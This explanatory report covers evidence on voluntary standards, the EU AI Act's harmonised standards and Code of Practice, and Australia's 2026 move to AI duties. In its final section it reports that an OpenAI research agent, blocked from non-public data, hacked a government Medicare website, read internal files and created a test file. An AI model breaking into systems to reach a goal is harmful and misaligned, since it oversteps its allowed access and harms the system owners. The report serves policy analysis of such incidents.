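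The published audits may make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have a financial reason to withhold a poor result, because the law's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination case. Enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of no complaints.

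The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses. The law was also only a few months old at the time. Publication later picked up somewhat, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024, still a small number for a city of that size.

### Falling transparency scores

More recent scores for AI developers are even lower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators.

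Part of the fall comes from changes to the scoring. The researchers replaced some indicators, made others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't explain that drop, but stricter indicators could explain some of it. The safest conclusions are about how companies scored in 2025 and how widely their scores varied. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, at about 75, 35 and 15.

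IBM came first in this index, while the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, ranked in the middle. In the White House study, the Forum's six members took the top six places and IBM scored 53%. A buyer looking for the most responsible developer would get different answers from the two, because the White House study scored safety promises and the index also scored disclosure about things like training data.

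### What is known about harm from AI

None of these studies measured whether anyone was better off. Wright and colleagues say that the missing audits make it impossible to know whether New York's law reduced or increased discrimination in hiring. In August 2025 Wang and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory AI policies worked. There still appears to be no published study comparing later incident rates at organisations that did and did not adopt responsible AI practices.

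The closest substitute for evidence on whether harm falls is opinion. In the 2025 Australian survey, 52% of organisations with AI standards or guidelines said they had gained "increased operational efficiency and reduced risk". That result combines two benefits, comes from the people who chose the standards, and has no comparison group.

A proper study would be difficult today because most organisations don't publish how many AI incidents they have or how much they use AI. Good practice would also distort the count, because it helps organisations notice more of their errors. Suppose a bank makes 40 AI errors a year and notices 10 of them. After adopting a standard, it makes 30 errors and notices 24. Its recorded incidents have more than doubled, although its customers are safer.

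### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

Chemical plants are easier to study because American law has made them report their toxic releases since the late 1980s, whether or not they join a voluntary programme. The best-known programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association adopted after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to management codes on matters such as pollution, process safety and talking to neighbours. In the first decade they reported their own progress, with no compulsory outside audit.

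A simple comparison of members with non-members would be misleading because companies choose whether to join. If careful companies join, the programme gets credit for care they were already taking. If companies with a bad record join to improve their image, the programme can look harmful even when it helps. Researchers call this selection bias, and it affects nearly every study of a voluntary standard.

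King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's toxic releases with what would be expected for its size and industry, and tracked how this changed so that a company's starting point didn't decide the result. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

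Tracking companies over time doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company might join just when it expects its pollution to rise. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. This estimate depends on the assumption that the instrument affects the plant's pollution only through membership, which nobody can fully test.

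The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced them by about three a year for every 100 plants, or roughly 69%. This is a large effect for a programme with so little enforcement. A likely reason is that managers already badly wanted to avoid accidents, and the codes told them how. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the harm from legal pollution falls mostly on other people.

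If that is the explanation, voluntary AI practice should work best on failures that cost the company money, such as a chatbot that promises refunds it shouldn't. It should do less to stop a hiring tool from rejecting good applicants from one group, since the employer never finds out what it lost.

### Standards with outside auditors

ISO 14001, for environmental management, is closer to ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor checks the company's system, and the company sets its own environmental targets. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities with large air emissions. They controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance record, and also modelled its decision to seek a certificate. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others.

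That average may hide a lot of variation. *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* (Barla, 2007) used monthly data on 37 mills. About a third of the certified mills had a significant change in one common measure of water pollution, but increases were as frequent as reductions. The sample is small and covers one industry, but mixed results are to be expected when a standard lets each company choose its own targets.

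The most relevant evidence on ISO 9001, a quality management standard, concerns injuries to workers. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that hadn't. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, so better managers may explain part of the business results.

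A standard aimed directly at safety seems to do more. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, but after allowing for this selection bias, the researchers estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might plausibly have a similar effect on the harms a company has listed as risks, but there is no reason to expect much effect on other harms.

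### Auditors, penalties and buyers

Outside audits help only if the auditor can afford to report bad news. The strongest evidence is an experiment, which avoids selection bias because chance decides who gets the treatment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly gave some of them a different system:

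- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A second team went back and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the old system, although accreditation adds some supervision.

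Penalties affect who joins as well as how members behave. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes. A forestry programme that could expel members attracted relatively clean companies, while Responsible Care attracted relatively dirty ones. Penalties can also come from outside the programme. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that American companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching closely. The size and target of a penalty matter too. In New York, for example, publishing a bad audit could leave an employer worse off than publishing nothing.

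Buyers can also make a voluntary standard close to compulsory. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, and a parts maker that depended on them had little choice. This is good evidence that buyers can spread a standard but weaker evidence that doing so reduces harm, because a supplier that only wants to keep a contract may do the minimum needed for the certificate. AI buyers have so far applied much less pressure. In the 2025 Australian survey, 67% of organisations used AI systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, the least common practice in the survey.

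### Whether AI is too different

A chemical plant makes much the same product for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, so an annual audit can be out of date before the next one. This suggests that the benefits seen in older industries are more likely to overstate than understate what an annual certificate would do for AI developers. The difference matters less for most deployers. A bank that has to name a responsible person, keep records and answer complaints is as tempted as a factory to comply only on paper.

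A bigger difference is in measurement. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because members and non-members had to report the same chemicals to the government. AI has no comparable record across companies. That gives little reason to expect voluntary AI standards to work better than the chemical industry's did, because a company that can't easily be caught breaking its promises has less incentive to keep them, and a company that does keep them has more trouble proving it.

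The comparison is weakest for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The studies above counted injuries, accidents and tonnes of pollution, which are common enough to compare statistically. Suppose each frontier developer has a 5% chance of a severe incident in any year, and a good safety standard would halve it. A study would need about 900 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 developers, half of them following the standard, that would take 90 years.

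Nuclear power also had few disasters to count, and its operators also had reason to care about each other's safety, because one accident could turn the public against all of them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits it with large improvements and describes how it pressured utilities by discussing their ratings in front of other chief executives. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, which had the legal power the institute lacked, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

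## European standards that give detail to a law, 2021 to 2026

Evidence from older industries suggests that standards do more good when someone outside the company can punish failure. The EU's AI Act makes this possible for high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act states general duties, and committees of experts write the standards that fill in the detail. By late 2026 only one of the planned standards had legal effect, and it covers how a company runs its processes. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, partly because the standards were late.

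### How a standard gets legal effect

The EU has made much of its product law in this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described the process for AI in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on certain subjects. It did so in May 2023, before the Act was final, and again in 2025.
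2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but do not draft.
3. Each draft goes out for a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and the national bodies then normally vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act. Among other things, it checks that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that other people can reproduce the tests.
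5. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, following the standard gives a presumption of conformity.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The presumption matters most in a dispute. Suppose an authority suspects that the hiring tool from the earlier examples breaks the Act's rules on risk management. If the tool's maker followed a listed standard for risk management, the authority has to show that the tool still breaks the rules. Otherwise, the maker has to show that its own method was good enough.

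Under product law, some manufacturers may skip an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds a condition for products that are also high-risk AI systems. Their manufacturers keep this option only if they follow harmonised standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. An outside assessment takes time and money, so these manufacturers have a strong reason to want the standards finished. Makers of hiring tools, by contrast, assess themselves whether or not they follow the standards.

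### From Article 9 to a draft standard

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It also tests the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Article sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

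JTC 21's more detailed version is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft of about 70 pages that went out for public enquiry in May 2026 under the number prEN 18228. It follows the methods of product safety, and some of its vocabulary comes from the standard for medical devices. For the hiring tool, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The company adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and uses it to write "risk acceptability criteria", both for individual risks and for the system as a whole.
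2. It traces how a hazard could lead to harm. Training data from a firm that mostly hired men would be a hazard, and the harm would be the rejection of qualified women.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with its criteria.
4. It reduces the risks that are too high. Under the Act, changes to the design come before other controls, and information and training for deployers come last.
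5. It tests the tool according to a written plan and judges whether the remaining risk meets the criteria.
6. After launch, it collects information on how the tool performs, and acts on it.

The company keeps the records in a risk management file. An inspector could ask for this file and check whether the company set the criteria before it had the test results. This would be harder to check under Article 9 alone.

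However, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company that wrote an impact ratio of 0.6 in its test plan could use the same number under this draft. It would have to defend 0.6 as an objective criterion and take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. The number would look weak if most makers of hiring tools used 0.8, but an inspector would have much less basis in the draft for objecting if they all used 0.6.

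An authority has more power than an ISO auditor because it can decide that a company's limit breaks the Act. But once the Commission lists the standard, a company that follows it is initially presumed to comply with the Act, even if it chose a lenient limit.

A method designed for injuries is also hard to apply to fundamental rights. A company can sensibly ask how often and how badly a machine will cut someone, but it can't decide in the same way that unlawful discrimination against 1% of applicants is acceptable. The draft addresses this problem in an annex that covers differences in how rights are protected and how to set criteria for interfering with them. The annex is informative, meaning it gives advice but contains no requirements.

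### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act and ruled the standard unsuitable, although companies were already using it and accepting it could have saved the EU time. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission found "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

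ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. In the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the aim is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 qualified women a year and nobody finds out. The company loses no sales and gets no complaints, so the risk to its objectives is small, but 50 women a year lose a fair chance at a job. The draft risk standard covers only risk in the Act's sense, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations".

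The difference is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest, because the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires might well have uncovered the problem. But the company would still decide what to do about it. A certified company should be able to reuse many of its procedures and records to comply with the Act, though the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity.

### The quality-management standard

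CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), to fill the gap. Quality in this standard means compliance, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, whereas in ordinary quality management it largely means giving customers what they need.

Article 17 lists 13 subjects on which a provider needs written policies, procedures or instructions. They include a strategy for complying with the Act, design control, testing before and after development, data management, monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents, contact with the authorities, and who in the company is responsible for what. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 gives companies in any sector a framework for these subjects and a clearer way to show that they meet the Article.

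Much of the list would be familiar to anyone who had worked with ISO/IEC 42001. One useful difference is that Article 17 applies to every provider of a high-risk system, so a company can't leave its riskiest product out of scope. It also requires the company to plan how it will report serious incidents to a public authority, whereas an ISO auditor might see only the company's internal record of them.

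CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert. The maker of the hiring tool can now get a presumption that its quality management meets Article 17. It can't yet get one for the tool's accuracy, training data or risk management, because the standards on those subjects aren't finished. CEN-CENELEC's claim in its announcement that "This standard changes everything" is therefore a considerable exaggeration. The EU's first harmonised standard for AI is a management-system standard, like the ISO document it replaced for this purpose.

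### The delays and the new deadlines

The standards bodies missed two deadlines, as the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts in an update from October 2026. The main dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | It updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
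| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging go out for enquiry |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first standard with legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The quality of the drafts caused some of the delay. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, each standard's scope and how the standards fitted together.

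CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a mistake that a trade union had found during the enquiry.

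CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but several will miss that date too. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* forecasts publication of the cybersecurity standard in January 2027, and its entry *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the standard on logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will be able to rely on it from about the start of September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

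The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. Its recitals cite late standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. The postponement is understandable, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant. But when a law's start date depends on its standards being finished, anyone who can slow down a standards committee gains some power over the law. The delays don't show that anyone did this on purpose, since the first standards on a new subject are slow to write anyway.

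Under the Omnibus, a type of system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it after the date. Most AI products change often, so this protection may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to delay a major redesign, including one that would make the product safer.

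### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have had legal duties since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

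The safety chapter has ten commitments. They take over most of what frontier developers had put in their safety frameworks, and settle several points that each company used to decide for itself:

| Subject | Usual company practice | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks | The company chooses | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attack; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
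| Thresholds | Often loosely worded | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Outside testing | By invitation | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can find nobody qualified |
| Reporting | The company publishes what it likes | A report on each model to the Commission's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | No common deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

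The shortest reporting deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, and an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably count as one.

Commitment 8, which covers who inside the company is responsible for severe risks, is hard to check without more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets it using practice from other safety-critical industries. A developer has to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance. It also has to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report adds a checklist, so a commitment that began as company practice now has guidance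 much like that for a standard.

As with the draft risk standard, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to explain the decision to the AI Office, which is more than most voluntary frameworks require.

Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

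The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Under the European Union's Omnibus, developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. A signatory can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still ask whether the signatory did enough.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers go well beyond those of the British and American institutes, which can't order a developer to delay a release. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. This would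 usually include a frontier developer's chatbot, but a shop that puts another firm's model on its help page would still answer to a national authority.

### Value questions in technical committees

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. Unlike a standard for a pressure vessel, which mostly covers engineering questions, a standard on bias has to address how much unequal treatment is too much, and CEN and CENELEC had little experience of fundamental rights. The paper also pointed out that the European Parliament could not veto a standard. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman mentions Parliament's right to object, but the Commission then decides what to do.

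In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) considered three ways the committees could handle such questions. The committees could answer them without a democratic mandate. They could write down only what everybody already agrees on, leaving the hard choices to AI companies. Laux and his co-authors preferred the third option, in which standards require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting so that people with a better claim to decide can do so locally.

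The draft risk standard comes closest to the second course. JTC 21 has left each provider to decide how much discrimination by a hiring tool is acceptable. This partly addresses the fear that a committee would impose its values, but it isn't obviously an improvement. Trade unions and consumer groups can argue with a committee, and anyone can comment on its drafts, but neither these groups nor the public have such access to a company's risk policy.

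JTC 21 can reasonably argue, as NIST can, that one document has to cover very different systems. Standards for particular uses could set numerical limits later, but someone would still have to choose them. Public reporting would be easier to introduce now. The Act requires providers to keep detailed technical documentation for the authorities, but rejected applicants have no general right to read it.

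### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying in Brussels, identified 143 members of JTC 21 for a report published in January 2025. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. The group objects that companies are helping to write rules for their own products, in meetings that outsiders can't follow. In questions it sent before publishing the report, printed in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it complained that there were no minutes and no list of participants.

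The European Commission has a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be closer than they seem, because a self-employed consultant could plausibly be classed as either corporate or independent. If the campaign group had classed eight of its roughly 79 corporate members as independents, companies would have been in the minority. Outsiders can't check which count is right, because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

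The number of participants probably understates the influence of large companies, since they can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of every kind, and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million. Such groups can take part in the discussions, but only the national standards bodies can vote. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, high costs and the way the standards bodies are run still make it hard for these groups to contribute.

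CEN and CENELEC reject the charge that the process is closed. They wrote in the October 2025 update that JTC 21 had gathered "the widest participation of stakeholders ever engaged in European AI standardization", and that every draft would still go to its working group and then to public enquiry. They also told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Some groups outside industry do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards. ANEC reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts had worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

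The Commission adds that the work needs people who know how to build AI. It doesn't want to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude every AI provider. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their names secret. The committee could publish each member's employer without excluding anyone. Its code of conduct currently forbids participants to reveal other attendees' names or employers when they use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes.

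Some of the secrecy exists because standards bodies earn money by selling standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an "overriding public interest" justified releasing harmonised standards that two non-profit groups had requested (Euronews, 2024). The Commission reads the ruling as covering finished standards listed in the Official Journal. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The commercial argument is more convincing for drafts, which a company might use instead of buying the final text, than for attendance lists.

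In a letter of April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then JTC 21 had finished the standard on quality management, but those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still in development.

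## From voluntary guidance to legal duties in 2026

The EU passed its AI law before the standards were ready. Australia began 2026 with guidance instead of a law, in the form of six recommended practices that it had no plan to make compulsory for companies. By November its government had promised a regulator, penalties and legal duties for frontier developers. Much of the change came from a single incident. In June an AI agent broke into a government website, and the government didn't find out for almost three months.

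### The agent and the Medicare website

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The company was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

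The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

The agent's task was harmless, so ordinary responsible AI practice might not have caught the risk. An impact assessment would probably have rated a tool for researching medical spending as low-risk, because nothing in its intended use suggests an attack on a government server. The danger came from what the agent could do when it met an obstacle.

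The government was angrier about the delay than about the break-in's effects:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
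| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, which came to light in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and officials took nine more to tell the Prime Minister's office. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29-day delay. Under a five-day rule, like the one in the EU's code for serious cybersecurity breaches, Services Australia would have received the email by 17 August. Such a rule also gives companies a slight incentive to search their logs less thoroughly.

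In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for how the company handled it. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

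### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the incident, together with the security agencies, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Services Australia had left the email unread for a day and a half, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It did not release the findings that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but it has since published the text.

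PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government, whose agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious hackers but had not designed them for an agent that breaks in while doing research. Officials were unsure whether, or how far, the incident was new in kind, so the government did not consider its wider policy and regulatory implications early on. PM&C expects more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

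Several of the recommendations would bring the government closer to frontier developers. It would explore secondments and staff exchanges with them, and encourage them to open research and safety operations in Australia so that it has more leverage over them. This makes sense because developers know far more about their models than any government does. But officials who hope to place staff at a company, or to attract its laboratory, may be slower to punish it.

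The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. This category is usefully wide, because even an agent's failed attempt to break in gives its developer important information. But accepting a recommendation to consider a rule commits a government to very little. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations created no reporting duty or start date.

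EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the government will also look at possible changes to the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Computer crime laws usually require that a person meant to break in, or at least knew that it might happen, and OpenAI says that this break-in was unintentional. A "failure to prevent" offence avoids that problem. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. In an AI version, the court would presumably have to decide which procedures were adequate for controlling an agent, and the published lists of good practice would be an obvious guide.

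### Standards that started with data centres

The Australian government had begun moving towards legislation before it knew about the break-in. On 15 July it announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and opened an Office of AI to write them. The Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* is mostly about electricity, water and copyright, and mentions safety only a few times, in passing. The law would require large data centres to back the new electricity generation they need, pay their share of the cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. Writers, artists and journalists would keep control over whether companies could train AI on their work.

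PM&C's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), covers large data centres and AI training. Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026) says the proposals apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more and include safety conditions, such as incident reporting, for companies that train frontier models. Conditions on training in Australia would do little about an incident like the one in June if the developer ran its agent in another country. The later duties apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, so they reach a foreign developer through its Australian customers.

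The government announced those duties on 10 November, the same day as its response to the review. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the six duties apply to developers of "the most technologically advanced models". That definition will need more work. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training is crude, but a company can check for itself whether it meets it.

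Australia does not yet have a bill to create the duties. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that the government had set no date for introducing one. Two weeks later, Neely wrote that the government intended to legislate the AI standards in early 2027, the same target as in July. Information Age on 1 December also expected dedicated safety legislation in 2027. The government has released draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care, but they cover other subjects. A frontier company that had another incident in Australia this month would have no AI-specific duty to report it.

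### The duties beside the 2025 guidance

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the main requirements. Most have some counterpart in the six practices that the government recommended in October 2025:

| Proposed duty | Closest part of the 2025 guidance | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | Measure and manage risks | A regulator can penalise a company that doesn't |
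| Publish a safety and security framework and keep it current | Share essential information, including tests for dangerous capabilities | Publication, where the guidance often settles for telling customers and partners |
| Keep security controls in place during development and deployment | Test and monitor, which covers security | Explicit coverage of models that the company has not released |
| Have outsiders evaluate models | Independent review of tests for higher-risk uses | The reviewers can no longer be the company's own staff |
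| Notify the regulator of incidents promptly | Report serious incidents to regulators or the public | A compulsory report to a particular body |

Risk management carries over almost unchanged. Published frameworks are also existing practice, though they come less from the Australian guidance than from the commitments frontier companies made in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI had a published framework when it broke into the Medicare website.

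Outside evaluation is a bigger change because the company must give evaluators access to the model, and possibly to versions without the public safeguards. Australia's AI Safety Institute would give the new regulator technical support. Outside evaluation could be the most expensive duty for companies and the most informative for the government, depending on details the government has yet to publish. An evaluator who gets three days with the finished product will learn much less than one who can test an internal model for a month.

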